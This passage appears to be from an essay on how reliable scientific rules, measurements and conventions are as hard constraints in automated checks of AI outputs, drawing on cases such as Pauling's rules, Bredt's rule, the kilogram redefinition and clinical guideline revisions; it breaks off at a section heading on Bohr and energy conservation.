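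In a letter that Verhaegh quotes, Quine replied that the thesis as he had used it was probably trivial, and that he had not put it forward as interesting in itself. This concession leaves room for evidence against constraints. If engineers inspect the pipe, test the meters, check the code and find nothing wrong, they can't save the law just by pointing out that some other assumption might be false. They need to find a false assumption that explains the readings.

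Grice and Strawson (1956), in *In Defense of a Dogma*, defended the analytic-synthetic distinction, which Quine rejected. They imagined one person who claims that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, and another who claims that the three-year-old is an adult. Listeners would disbelieve the first claim, but a convincing demonstration by the child would change their minds. They would not understand the second, and no demonstration could show it to be literally true. Grice and Strawson accepted that people might one day reject any form of words, but they distinguished between admitting that a statement was false and changing the concepts in it. On their view, people can reject an analytic statement only by changing its concepts.

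Pigden replies in *Two Dogmatists* that people's ability to agree on where to draw a distinction doesn't show that it rests on a real difference. Quine doubted that anyone could cleanly separate a change of meaning from a change of belief, though he later wrote that someone who denies a basic law of logic only changes the subject.

Even if Grice and Strawson are right, their distinction gives limited protection to a constraint in software. The software contains a form of words or a formula, and they agreed that this could change. Suppose a program rejects any record that describes a 19-year-old as an adult. If the legislature lowers the age of majority from 21 to 18, the program will start rejecting correct records, although nobody has discovered that the old rule was false.

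Michael Friedman, whose objection Carlson discusses, argues that some principles make a test possible and so are not themselves being tested. Newton's second law equates force with mass times acceleration, and Newton needed the calculus to express acceleration because it is an instantaneous rate of change. An astronomer who compares the law of gravitation with an orbit is therefore using the calculus, not testing it. Friedman also argues that Quine cannot explain this difference by people's greater attachment to the calculus, because the calculus was then as new as the laws of motion.

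Carlson replies that Quine's web allows this kind of dependence. A person can accept the calculus without Newton's laws of motion but can't make sense of those laws without the calculus. This explains why scientists hold the calculus fixed during a test. Evidence might still lead them to replace it, but they would first need a new way to formulate their theories. Friedman also accepts that such principles can change in a scientific revolution. Both accounts support holding some principles fixed during a particular check, which is a weaker commitment than treating them as inviolable.

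Elliott Sober's objection has the most practical value. He considers a woman who takes a pregnancy test. Her conclusion depends on assumptions about how the test works, but the result doesn't change her confidence in those assumptions, because other people have already established the test's reliability through different experiments. Scientists likewise try to use background assumptions that they have independent reason to believe, so the assumptions and the hypothesis are not equally open to doubt.

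Verhaegh answers that this is compatible with Quine, who argued only that logic doesn't settle where the fault lies. Scientists can have good reasons of other kinds for deciding where it lies. Pierre Duhem, the French physicist who first defended holism, called the ability to judge such reasons "good sense".

Sober's point suggests testing the parts of an oversight check separately. Engineers can calibrate the meters against a known flow, pressure-test the pipe, and run the code on cases where they know the answer. Each test narrows down what a later violation could mean. His example is less convincing for a system that runs the same check thousands of times. One positive pregnancy test is little evidence of how reliable the test is, but if a whole batch came back positive, including for men, we would conclude that the batch was faulty. Repeated violations can also help locate a fault. If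 the readings disagree on every pipe, the code is a likely cause, whereas a lasting disagreement on one pipe suggests a leak or a bad meter there.

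## How often do empirical rules fail, and how can that be counted?

The leaking pipe example used invented fault rates. For a real constraint, somebody has to measure them, as chemists and physicists have done for some of their empirical rules.

### What to count

European naturalists believed that all swans were white until they found black swans in Australia. They could then reject the claim, narrow it to "all swans native to Europe are white", or restate it as "most swans are white". These revisions have different consequences for a program that uses the claim as a constraint. The program can still use the narrowed claim to reject a report of a native black swan in Europe, but it can't use "most swans are white" to reject a report of any single swan.

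People tend to repair a useful rule before they discard it. Rules will therefore seem more durable if we count only rejected rules than if we also count those that were narrowed or restated.

The count also needs a denominator, and one option is time in use. If a set of rules has been in use for a combined 3,000 years and scientists have revised 15 of them, the rate is one revision per 200 years of use. Dividing by the number of rules instead would make the newest ones look too reliable, because they have had little time to fail. The other option is the number of times someone applied a rule and also knew the right answer. This second rate is more useful for oversight, and it can be high even for a rule that nobody has ever revised.

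Famous overthrows are a poor sample for either purpose. Historians write about Newton and Einstein, and hardly ever about a rule of thumb that went on working. They also overlook rules that failed quietly, when specialists added an exception and moved on. A fair count picks the rules first, for instance every named rule in a 1950 textbook, and only then looks up what happened to them. (Conventions are easier to count, because a committee usually dates and publishes each change, whether to a clinical guideline or to the definition of a crystal.)

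### The rule of three

Suppose that engineers try a constraint on n outputs that they know to be correct, and it accepts all of them. The constraint may still wrongly reject some share p of correct outputs. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

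p ≈ 3/n

If a rule has no failures in 300 tests, the rule of three lets engineers say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper limit is about 0.1%, which still allows up to a thousand wrong rejections a day in a system that produces a million correct outputs a day. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

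The bound applies only to the kind of case the engineers tested. Suppose that 1 test case in 1,000 comes from unfamiliar conditions, and that the constraint fails in all of those and nowhere else. The chance that 300 tests find no failure is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. If the engineers then move the system to a place where a fifth of the cases are unfamiliar, the constraint will reject a fifth of the correct outputs, because the 1% ceiling held only for the old conditions. More tests under those conditions would mostly repeat what the engineers already knew.

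### Pauling's rules and 5,000 oxides

In 1929 the chemist Linus Pauling published five rules about how atoms are arranged in ionic crystals. In an oxide, positively charged ions (cations) sit among negatively charged oxygen ions. The oxygens nearest a cation form the corners of a polyhedron around it, such as a tetrahedron for four oxygens or an octahedron for six. The rules describe these polyhedra and how they connect.

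Chemists had used Pauling's five rules for ninety years before anyone tested them all on a large scale. *The Limited Predictive Power of the Pauling Rules* (George, Waroquiers and colleagues, 2020) reports a computer analysis of about 5,000 known oxides from a crystal database.

| Rule | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The relative sizes of cation and oxygen fix how many oxygens surround the cation | 66% of tested surroundings agreed |
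| 2 | The strengths of the bonds reaching an oxygen add up to 2, which cancels its charge | About 20% of oxygen atoms came within 0.01 |
| 3 | Polyhedra that share edges, and especially faces, make a crystal less stable | 63% of connected pairs shared corners, 27% edges, 10% faces |
| 4 | Cations with a high charge and few neighbours tend not to share parts of their polyhedra | 60% of structures agreed |
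| 5 | Each kind of cation has the same surroundings throughout a crystal | About 70% of structures agreed |

Only 13% of the structures met all of rules 2 to 5. George and colleagues left out the first rule because the result would depend heavily on which table of atomic sizes they used. If a program for proposing new oxides had enforced those four rules as hard constraints, it could not have proposed 87% of the oxides in the test, even though they all exist.

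The second rule had the most exceptions. In quartz, silicon has a charge of +4 and four oxygen neighbours, so each of its bonds has a strength of 4/4 = 1. Each oxygen touches two silicons, so its bond strengths add up to 2, which cancels its charge of −2. In indium phosphate, a phosphorus bond has a strength of 5/4 and an indium bond has a strength of 3/6. Some oxygens touch one phosphorus and one indium, which gives a total of 1.75 instead of 2, and others touch one phosphorus and two indiums, which gives 2.25.

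Indium phosphate breaks the rule at a tolerance of 0.01 but satisfies it at 0.25. Pauling wrote only that the charge "tends to" balance, so any tolerance is added when the rule is encoded. Some compounds would fail at any reasonable tolerance. In one cadmium tantalum oxide, for example, the strengths of the bonds reaching certain oxygens add up to 1 instead of 2.

The figures in the table also have different denominators. The second rule's 20% is a share of atoms, the third rule's figures are shares of pairs, and the last two are shares of whole crystals. A crystal contains many atoms and has to satisfy several rules, so it has many chances to fail. Any long list of constraints likewise gives an output many chances to fail. If each of 20 constraints wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs, and they fail independently, together they reject about 18%.

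George and colleagues looked for conditions under which the rules hold more often. Leaving out cations with more than eight neighbours cut face-sharing to under 2% of pairs, but raised the share of compounds that met all four rules only from 13% to 20%. Restricting the rules to particular chemical families looked unpromising, since silicon and phosphorus are adjacent in the periodic table but follow the rules very differently.

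The second rule held almost perfectly in 221 materials whose polyhedra are highly symmetrical. Simple, symmetrical crystals like these also make good textbook examples. If a chemist had tested only those 221 and found no exceptions, the rule of three would have put the failure rate among such materials below 1.4%. But among all the oxides, about 80% of oxygen atoms miss the rule's target.

Because all 5,000 structures were real, George and colleagues measured how often correct structures break the rules, but not how often wrong ones do. This matters for oversight because a rule that most real crystals break could still be useful for ranking candidates, if impossible crystals break it more often or by a larger margin.

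Gibbs, Hawthorne and Brown (2022) defend the rules in *Pauling's rules for oxide-based minerals*, a review in *American Mineralogist*. They point out that scientists have used the rules to understand glasses, melts, solutions and mineral surfaces as well as crystals. The first rule's failures don't surprise them, because the rule treats atoms as spheres of fixed size, but quantum mechanical calculations show that the radius of a bonded oxygen shrinks from about 1.38 ångströms next to sodium to 0.64 next to nitrogen. They offer a modified first rule. They also show that the second rule has a physical basis, because Pauling's bond strength corresponds closely to the density of electrons between the two atoms.

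But the second rule also assumes that a bond between two given elements has the same strength whatever its length, and many studies have shown that the strength varies with length. Mineralogists now use an equation from 1973 that relates the two, and with it they can predict bond lengths and locate light atoms such as lithium in a crystal.

This defends the ideas behind the rules better than it defends the 1929 wording. An engineer who copied the five rules out of a textbook would get the original wording, which George and colleagues describe as still in wide use. The rules look sturdy if we count revisions, since chemists have only adjusted them slightly in ninety years, but they would make very poor hard constraints if we count how often they fail when applied.

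### Bredt's rule

Bredt's rule has the opposite record, since it was spectacularly overturned but apparently fails rarely in everyday use. It concerns molecules in which three separate chains of atoms join two carbon atoms, the bridgeheads, forming a small cage. The German chemist Julius Bredt noticed that when reactions removed water from such molecules to form a double bond, the bond never appeared at a bridgehead, and in 1924 he stated this as a rule. The rule makes sense because the two carbons of a double bond and the atoms attached to them are most stable when they lie in one plane, and a small cage forces them out of it.

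The observation became a prohibition in textbooks. According to UCLA's *Organic chemists take on “Bredt’s Rule” 100 years later*, many textbooks describe the molecules that would break the rule, known as anti-Bredt olefins, as "forbidden" or too unstable to form.

Chemists knew early on that a large enough cage can hold a nearly flat double bond, but they disagreed about how large it had to be. One measure, S, counts the atoms in the cage other than the two bridgeheads. According to *Complete Computational Exploration of Eight-Carbon Hydrocarbon Chemical Space*, the chemist Fawcett first suggested that molecules with S of 9 or more should be possible. Others later made short-lived ones with S of 7 and even 4.

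Exceptions existed well before 2024, but chemists disagreed about whether they counted against the rule. *Photochemistry of an Anti-Bredt Olefin* (Bezabih, Sacchetta and colleagues, 2026) lists several from the 1990s and one from 2019, and notes the argument that their rings were large enough, and their double bonds flat enough, for the rule to still hold. *Palladium‐Catalyzed Annulations of an Anti‐Bredt Olefin* (Walters, Deliaval and colleagues, 2026) credits several earlier laboratories with breaking the rule in small rings in specific cases. Two people could therefore count different numbers of failures from the same list of molecules.

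The 2024 result was harder to dismiss. *A solution to the anti-Bredt olefin synthesis problem* (2024), by McDermott, Walters and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a general method for making anti-Bredt olefins. It starts with a stable cage carrying a silicon group next to the bridgehead and a second group that leaves easily. Fluoride removes the silicon group, the second group leaves, and a double bond forms at the bridgehead. The product is too unstable to keep, so they include another chemical that reacts with it at once to form a stable compound. One of their molecules has bridges of two, two and one carbons, so S is 5. Its double bond is twisted by 35.5 degrees, with a strain of 55 kilocalories per mole. Walters and colleagues put the limit of stability at about 21.

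Chemists have since built on the method. Walters and colleagues used a palladium catalyst to join the same strained molecule to indole compounds, with yields of up to 54% in their optimization experiments, even though both reacting partners exist only briefly. Bezabih and colleagues simulated how light would affect such a molecule and predicted products that nobody has yet made. The UCLA group went on to study cubene and quadricyclene, two cage-shaped molecules. UCLA's *Organic chemists take-on more rule-breaking molecules* reports that their double bonds are so distorted that they are closer to one and a half bonds than to two.

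Whether Bredt's rule has failed depends on how it is worded. It is false that no double bond can form at a bridgehead, even if the rule is limited to small cages. But the claim that nobody can isolate a molecule with a double bond at the bridgehead of a very small cage still fits the UCLA results. Miquel Solà, a chemist at the University of Girona, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Organic chemists break century-old Bredt's rule* (2024) that the rule doesn't apply generally and that the new molecules are too reactive to isolate.

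The rule still guides laboratory work in that last form. In *Rongalite addition to dienones*, a paper from May 2026, chemists tried to close a ring and got none of the product they wanted. They attributed this to an intermediate that would have violated Bredt's rule, and suggested that a larger ring might have worked. An AI system that flagged small bridgehead double bonds in a proposed synthesis would give chemists useful advice, but a system that could never propose such bonds could not have found the 2024 method.

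Failures of a rule are also hard to count when people believe the rule, because they rarely test it. Neil Garg, who leads the UCLA group, said that chemists weren't exploring molecules that break Bredt's rule because they thought they couldn't. Chemists carried out an enormous number of reactions over a century, but few were attempts to break the rule. Only those attempts count toward the n in the rule of three, so the prohibition keeps n small. The same would happen with an AI system under a hard constraint, since it would never produce the outputs that might show the constraint to be wrong.

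### Error bars that are too short

Some constraints are numbers with a margin, such as "the electron's charge lies within this range". Physicists have measured the fundamental constants repeatedly and published an estimate of the likely error each time, so the earlier estimates can be checked against later results.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, reviewed this history and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. Their "surprise index" is the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. The index would be 2% if new results scattered around the old value as its reported error implied. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that the actual figure is between about 10% and 40%.

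In 1912 Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge. Fifteen years later his result turned out to be off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. That value was an auxiliary assumption, a background claim he needed to calculate the charge from his oil-drop measurements.

Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, covered far more ground, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For two measurements x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity, with reported uncertainties u₁ and u₂, he calculated

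z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

which is the disagreement in units of the combined uncertainty. For example, 10.0 ± 0.3 and 12.5 ± 0.4 give z = 2.5/0.5 = 5. If errors followed the normal bell curve and scientists estimated them correctly, z would exceed 5 about once in 1.8 million pairs.

| Measurements | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
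| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Bailey compared all pairs of measurements, rather than later ones with earlier ones, so his percentages are not surprise indices. The figures for constants also come from only seven quantities, one of which, Newton's gravitational constant, is notoriously hard to measure. But removing old results did not make large disagreements rarer in most fields, so the problem isn't confined to old measurements. Covering 95% of the disagreements about constants would take a margin of 7.2 combined uncertainties instead of the usual 2.

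The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, takes a calmer view of the record, judging that values by and large show a "dull progression" towards greater precision around the first results. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes this judgment and disagrees with it. Bailey's figures partly support both views. In particle physics, 84% of pairs agree to within two combined uncertainties, but very large disagreements are tens of thousands of times more common than the bell curve predicts.

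Agreement between measurements is weaker evidence than it looks. Between 1935 and 1941, physicists' measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one, a case that *Escape from Zanzibar* discusses as a bandwagon effect. Henrion and Fischhoff cite six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well before 1973. Later, more precise measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. The rule of three assumes independent tests, but laboratories that share a method or an expectation do not test independently. Bailey argues that checks can never be wholly independent, because measurements of the same quantity always share some people, equipment, theory or biases.

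These revisions were frequent but small. The error in the speed of light was about 0.006%, so a check that allowed 1% either way would have passed the old value and the new one alike, and Millikan's too. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, finds the same pattern in the recommended values of Planck's constant since 1941, which converge overall but sometimes jump by more than their error bars allow. For a numerical constraint, then, much of the risk lies in the margin, which engineers can widen at little cost if the errors they want to catch are large. (For the speed of light the question no longer arises, because metrologists have since fixed its value by definition.)

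### Will today's theories go the way of the old ones?

Some philosophers argue from the history of science that most successful theories of the past proved false, so most successful theories of the present probably are too. This argument, called the pessimistic induction, draws on a list Larry Laudan published in 1981 of once-successful theories that scientists later abandoned. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and physicists treated heat as a fluid, caloric, and light as a wave in an invisible medium, the aether. Laudan himself used the list to dispute the claim that a theory's success shows it to be at least roughly true. If the pessimistic induction is right, no constraint taken from current science deserves to be inviolable.

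Laudan's list of famous overturned theories doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the total number of theories that scientists accepted. Laudan also chose the cases to make a point, and a random sample of the theories accepted in, say, 1850 might suggest a very different rate.

Ludwig Fahrbach replies that most of Laudan's examples come from before the twentieth century, and that the volume of scientific work has grown exponentially. If it doubles every 20 years, seven eighths of all the work ever done falls within the last 60. Fahrbach argues that the best-supported theories, such as the periodic table and the germ theory of disease, have been stable over that period. In his view, Laudan's sample misses the recent work that makes up most of science, in which theories have had to pass many more tests.

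However, when scientific work grows exponentially, most of it is recent at any date. With the same doubling time, a physicist in 1900 could have said that seven eighths of all scientific work had appeared since 1840, and that Newton's law of gravitation had survived it. Fahrbach can answer that the absolute amount of evidence is now far greater. This is persuasive for the germ theory, which doctors and microbiologists rely on daily in many different ways, but less so where most of the new work repeats familiar conditions. For example, chemists added millions of compounds to the literature after 1924 but very few tests of Bredt's rule.

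The pessimistic induction is also about theories, whereas a constraint is usually a formula or a narrow generalization, which can stay in use after the theory it came from is abandoned. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects at each angle, assuming that light was a vibration of the aether. Physicists gave up the aether but kept his equations, which lens designers still use. Newton's law of gravitation mispredicts Mercury's orbit, but its error for a pillow crossing a room is far too small for a webcam to detect.

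## When do conventions and professional guidelines change?

Because metrologists fixed the speed of light by definition, a laboratory that measures a different value has faulty equipment. A cardiology guideline to prescribe a certain drug is also a committee's decision, but a clinical trial can show that the drug does harm.

The value for the speed of light is a stipulation, meaning a decision about how to use a word, unit or format. The advice about the drug is a recommended practice, which rests on evidence about what works. People call both conventions, but only a recommended practice can turn out to be factually wrong.

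### Twelve planets, then eight

From 1992, astronomers found many bodies orbiting beyond Neptune, and Pluto looked like one of them. *Planet*, an encyclopedia entry from the French celestial mechanics institute IMCCE, traces the debate about the word "planet" to one of these bodies, 2003 UB313, which seemed to be larger than Pluto. It was hard to say why Pluto was a planet and 2003 UB313 was not.

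On 16 August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU) published a draft definition of a planet under which the Solar System would have had 12 planets, including Pluto and the asteroid Ceres (IAU, 2006). On 24 August its members passed a different definition, which requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Pluto fails the third condition, which left eight planets. The count went from a proposed 12 to eight in eight days because the members preferred another definition, not because anyone had learned something new about Pluto.

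Engineers can therefore enforce "the Solar System has eight planets" without worrying that a telescope observation will refute it. But the definition covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, so a program that applied it to other stars would reject every planet there. Some experts also never adopted it. An IAU vice president described the union's resolutions as non-binding, and in October 2006 the AAS Division for Planetary Sciences (2006), a society of planetary scientists, told teachers that people in the field definitely did not all agree on the definition. Engineers should specify whose definition the constraint enforces.

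### The kilogram

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder. Metrologists occasionally took the cylinder out of storage and compared it with its official copies. According to *Kilogram*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, most of the copies gained mass relative to the cylinder, by an average of about 50 micrograms in a century. The cylinder may have been losing mass instead, but by definition it always had a mass of exactly 1 kilogram. The units of force, pressure and energy depend on the kilogram, so any drift affected them too.

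The General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM), the diplomatic body responsible for the metric system, adopted a new definition of the kilogram in 2018. The CGPM (2018) resolution fixes the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum mechanics, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds and derives the kilogram from it. The new definition replaced the old one on 20 May 2019.

Before that date, the cylinder's mass was exact and laboratories had to measure the Planck constant. Since then, the reverse has been true. At the time of the change, laboratories knew the cylinder's mass with a standard uncertainty of about 10 micrograms. So "this cylinder has a mass of exactly 1 kilogram" was a safe hard constraint for 130 years and then became an empirical claim, without any change to the cylinder. The same happened to the temperature of water's triple point, at which ice, liquid and vapour coexist.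 It used to be exactly 273.16 kelvin, and laboratories now have to measure it.

### A belief that became a definition

Until 1992 the International Union of Crystallography defined a crystal as a substance whose atoms, molecules or ions form a regularly ordered, repeating three-dimensional pattern. The definition included a belief about the world, although it looks like a stipulation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) explains that since 1784 scientists had assumed that long-range order requires repetition. Lifshitz's *What is a crystal?* (2007) says that crystallographers used "order" and "periodicity" as synonyms.

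One consequence was a ban on fivefold symmetry, the property of looking the same after a fifth of a turn. The proof is short. Suppose a repeating pattern has this symmetry, and take the two nearest points around which one can make such a turn. Call the distance between them d. Turn each point around the other by 72 degrees, in opposite directions, so that both move to the same side of the line between them. The symmetry guarantees that the two new positions are also centres of fivefold symmetry, but the distance between them is

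d(1 − 2 cos 72°) ≈ 0.38d

which is impossible, because the original two were the nearest. With quarter turns the new distance is d, so there is no contradiction.

On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman, working at the US standards institute, examined a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese under an electron microscope. He saw rings of ten sharp dots, which indicate that atoms are in order. Further tests showed that the alloy had fivefold symmetry, which was considered impossible in crystals. *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011), the Academy's account for the public, describes how the head of his laboratory handed him a textbook, and how a journal immediately rejected his paper in 1984. Many colleagues said he had a twin crystal, two ordinary crystals grown together in a way that imitates fivefold symmetry. He had already looked for signs of twinning and found none.

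After Shechtman published his data in another journal that November, crystallographers around the world remembered getting similar patterns. They had attributed the patterns to twin crystals and put them away in drawers. Linus Pauling, who wrote the rules for ionic crystals, defended the twin explanation and wrote that crystallographers could stop worrying about the basis of their science.

The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to Shechtman's alloy, the first known quasicrystal, which is ordered but never repeats. The mistake was assuming that every ordered solid repeats. In 1992 the union provisionally redefined a crystal as "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram", which means roughly that it scatters radiation into sharp spots.

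Crystallographers could have kept the old definition and called the alloy something else. Lifshitz considers the objection that definitions are never right or wrong, and that a century of theorems about "crystals" holds only for the repeating kind. He replies that readers of older work just need to remember that the word may have its old meaning there. The objection is right about the word, since giving the alloy another name would have done no harm. But crystallographers also used the definition to decide which observations to believe, which a committee can't settle by vote.

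Engineers can check a constraint for the same problem by considering how they would interpret a surprising measurement under it. The constraint is a stipulation if it would only change what they call the result, but it contains an empirical claim if it would require them to reject the result as an error.

The definition of "crystal" changed again in March 2021, this time to help students. In *Change to the definition of "crystal" in the IUCr Online Dictionary*, Brock recalls that three crystallographers told her the existing wording was correct but hard to teach. The union's nomenclature commission added a second definition, based on how the atoms are arranged. All 39 members who voted approved it, and Brock expects the entry will almost certainly change again.

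### How long clinical recommendations last

A more worrying reason recommended practices change is that they may be wrong. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) measured how often the strongest recommendations in American cardiology change. They compared 11 guidelines that the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published between 1998 and 2007 with the next revision of each. Four reviewers traced every class I recommendation, which means that doctors should carry out the treatment or procedure.

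Of 619 recommendations, 495 (80.0%) survived. The committees downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%). An omission doesn't necessarily mean that a committee had changed its mind, so 20% is an upper estimate of how often the advice proved wrong in the committees' eyes. Recommendations with better evidence lasted longer:

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Share retained at the next revision |
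|---|---|
| Several randomized trials | 90.5% |
| One randomized trial, or observational data | 81.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

After Neuman and colleagues adjusted for differences between guidelines, the odds of a change were still more than three times as high for both weaker categories as for recommendations backed by several trials. One guideline retained 94.1% of its recommendations and another only 15.4%, though the second figure has a very wide margin of error. If every revision kept 80% of the recommendations, about half of the original ones would remain after three.

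Other studies have found similar rates. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* searched for new evidence on 113 recommendations from Spanish guidelines that were about four to five years old, and found that 25 potentially needed an update. *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?* covers 44 topics in Australian stroke guidelines that experts have updated continually since 2017. The experts added new studies on 40 topics but changed their recommendations on only eight, with six more under revision.

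Complete reversals seem to be rarer. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) found only 11 in 129 guidelines from three decades. It counted a reversal only if a society advised against something it had once recommended and didn't replace it with another recommendation. In one case, a 2010 guideline suggested the drug pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis because a single trial had found that it reduced deaths. Nine later trials found no improvement in short-term survival, and the 2018 guideline withdrew the suggestion. Gholami and colleagues suspect that reversals are rare partly because researchers seldom test existing recommendations rigorously and specialist societies can be slow to accept contrary results.

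Recommendations based on better evidence also do not always last longer, although they did in Neuman's cardiology table. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,182 recommendations from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence between March 2020 and August 2022. The median recommendation lasted 739 days. Those based on committee consensus also lasted 739 days, but those based on quantitative evidence lasted only 321.

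Some of these updates were only editorial, such as a corrected link, and just 60 recommendations had quantitative evidence behind them. But a plausible explanation is that researchers were running trials of COVID-19 treatments so quickly that new trials soon followed the ones the recommendations were based on. Much of the consensus advice was about how to organize services, which may have attracted fewer studies. A recommendation can last because it is right, or because few people test it, as with Bredt's rule.

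Engineers also cannot tell how good the evidence is from the word "strong" in a guideline. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* examined 7,582 recommendations that 23 American medical societies issued between 2019 and 2023. The societies rated 30% of them as strong, but only 10% had strong evidence.

Even a recommendation that nobody revises will have exceptions. The AHA/ACC (2016) guideline on artery disease in the legs describes guidelines as suited to "most, but not all, circumstances" and warns against substituting them for clinical judgment. A hard constraint based on such a guideline would, from the day of publication, reject correct treatment plans for unusual patients.

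### Constraints with dates

A stipulation can safely be a hard constraint if it carries a version and an expiry date. The record for the old kilogram might read: "The prototype has a mass of exactly 1 kilogram. Source: CGPM. In force from 1889 to 19 May 2019." A program can then apply the version in force on the date an output concerns. It needs the old versions too, because a replaced rule remains correct for its own period, as *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) points out about formal amendments.

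Engineers usually don't know in advance when a stipulation will change, but they can set an expiry date, after which the program stops enforcing the constraint until somebody confirms it. The IAU's General Assembly meets every three years, so the definition of a planet could expire at each meeting. A practice should have an expiry date too. American cardiology guidelines, for example, generally get a full revision every five years. But an expiry date doesn't make a practice safe to enforce without exception, because a new trial could overturn it before then and some patients are already exceptions.

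Dated records still need people to maintain them. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 AI models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. Many of these rules are stipulations, such as which services a doctor may bill together. For each answer, he recorded the source, the date he consulted it, the sentence supporting the answer and the date the rule took effect. A program rechecks the quoted sentences. But his answer on acute rheumatic fever didn't match the current guideline, and in October 2026 he corrected it and rescored the models. Rechecking a quotation may not reveal that a newer edition exists elsewhere.

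Epstein's results also suggest keeping conventions in a file that the model consults. Without help, the models answered between 51.5% and 92.7% of the questions correctly. Of the 791 failures across all models, 684 were wrong answers that the model corrected once it had the text of the rule. A rule in a file is also much easier to update than one the model learned in training.

### A correct answer marked wrong

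Suppose engineers copy "the Solar System has nine planets" from a 2005 textbook into an automatic check. They ask a language model 100 times how many planets there are. The model was trained on newer texts, so it answers "eight" 90 times and "nine" 10 times. The check rejects the 90 correct answers and records an accuracy of 10%, when the true figure is 90%.

The engineers then train the model on the answers that passed. All of these are "nine", so the model learns to answer "nine" almost every time. Its true accuracy falls to nearly zero, but its recorded accuracy rises to nearly 100%, so the training looks like a great success to the engineers.

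A constraint that specifies dates would require "eight" for any date from 24 August 2006 onward and would still accept "nine" for a question about the planets astronomers recognized in 2000. The engineers could also have found the mistake by looking at the answers the check rejected. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions that include the current answer, the outdated one and two that were never right, to distinguish outdated knowledge from ordinary error. In the planet example, all 90 rejected answers match a newer version of the rule, which suggests the check is out of date.

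This happens with real tests of AI models. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five popular sets of factual questions, including one whose answer key still gave China as the most populous country after India had overtaken it. Among questions whose answers change over time, between 24% and 64% of the keys were outdated by July 2025. The model GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and lost the mark on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the set. (These figures are approximate, because an automated search supplied the current answers and was right in about 90% of the cases that people reviewed.)

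Giving a model relevant text can make its answers less accurate if the text is old. One of the five sets supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, the answers of the model Qwen2.5-7B matched current facts more often than they matched the old answer key, by 2.7 percentage points. With the passages, they matched the old key more often, by 12.2 points.

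## Have conservation laws ever failed?

Several conservation laws have failed, including the conservation of parity, which nearly all physicists still accepted in 1956. They failed even though conservation laws look like the safest physical constraints to treat as inviolable. People can't change the conservation of energy, for example, and physicists don't expect experiments to overturn it soon.

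A conservation law fixes only the total amount of a quantity in a closed system, one that exchanges none of that quantity with its surroundings. The quantity can change form or move around inside the system. As a pillow falls, for instance, gravitational energy becomes energy of motion.

### Noether's theorem

In 1918 the German mathematician Emmy Noether proved that conservation laws follow from symmetries. A symmetry here is a change that leaves the laws of motion unchanged. For example, an experiment should give the same result if someone repeats it tomorrow or moves the whole apparatus a metre to the left. Noether's theorem covers symmetries that come in any amount, however small, such as shifts in time or place. For each one, some quantity stays constant.

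Energy goes with shifts in time. Suppose that gravity were weaker on Mondays. Someone could lift a weight on Monday, lower it on Tuesday, and get back more energy than she had put in. In symbols, a weight of mass m and speed v has the energy

E = ½mv² + V(x, t)

where V is its potential energy at height x and time t. Differentiating gives

dE/dt = v(m dv/dt + ∂V/∂x) + ∂V/∂t

By Newton's second law, m dv/dt equals the force, −∂V/∂x, so the bracket is zero and dE/dt = ∂V/∂t. The weight's energy can change only if its potential energy at a fixed height changes over time, as it would if the strength of gravity varied from day to day.

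Conservation of momentum corresponds to symmetry under shifts in position. If the potential energy of two bodies depends only on their separation, x₁ − x₂, moving both by the same amount leaves that energy unchanged. The forces on the two bodies are then equal and opposite, as Newton's third law states, so one gains whatever momentum the other loses.

Noether's theorem is mathematics, so no experiment can refute it, but it rests on two premises. The equations of motion must come from a principle of least action, which excludes friction, and the symmetry must actually hold, which only observation can settle.

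### Bohr gives up exact conservation

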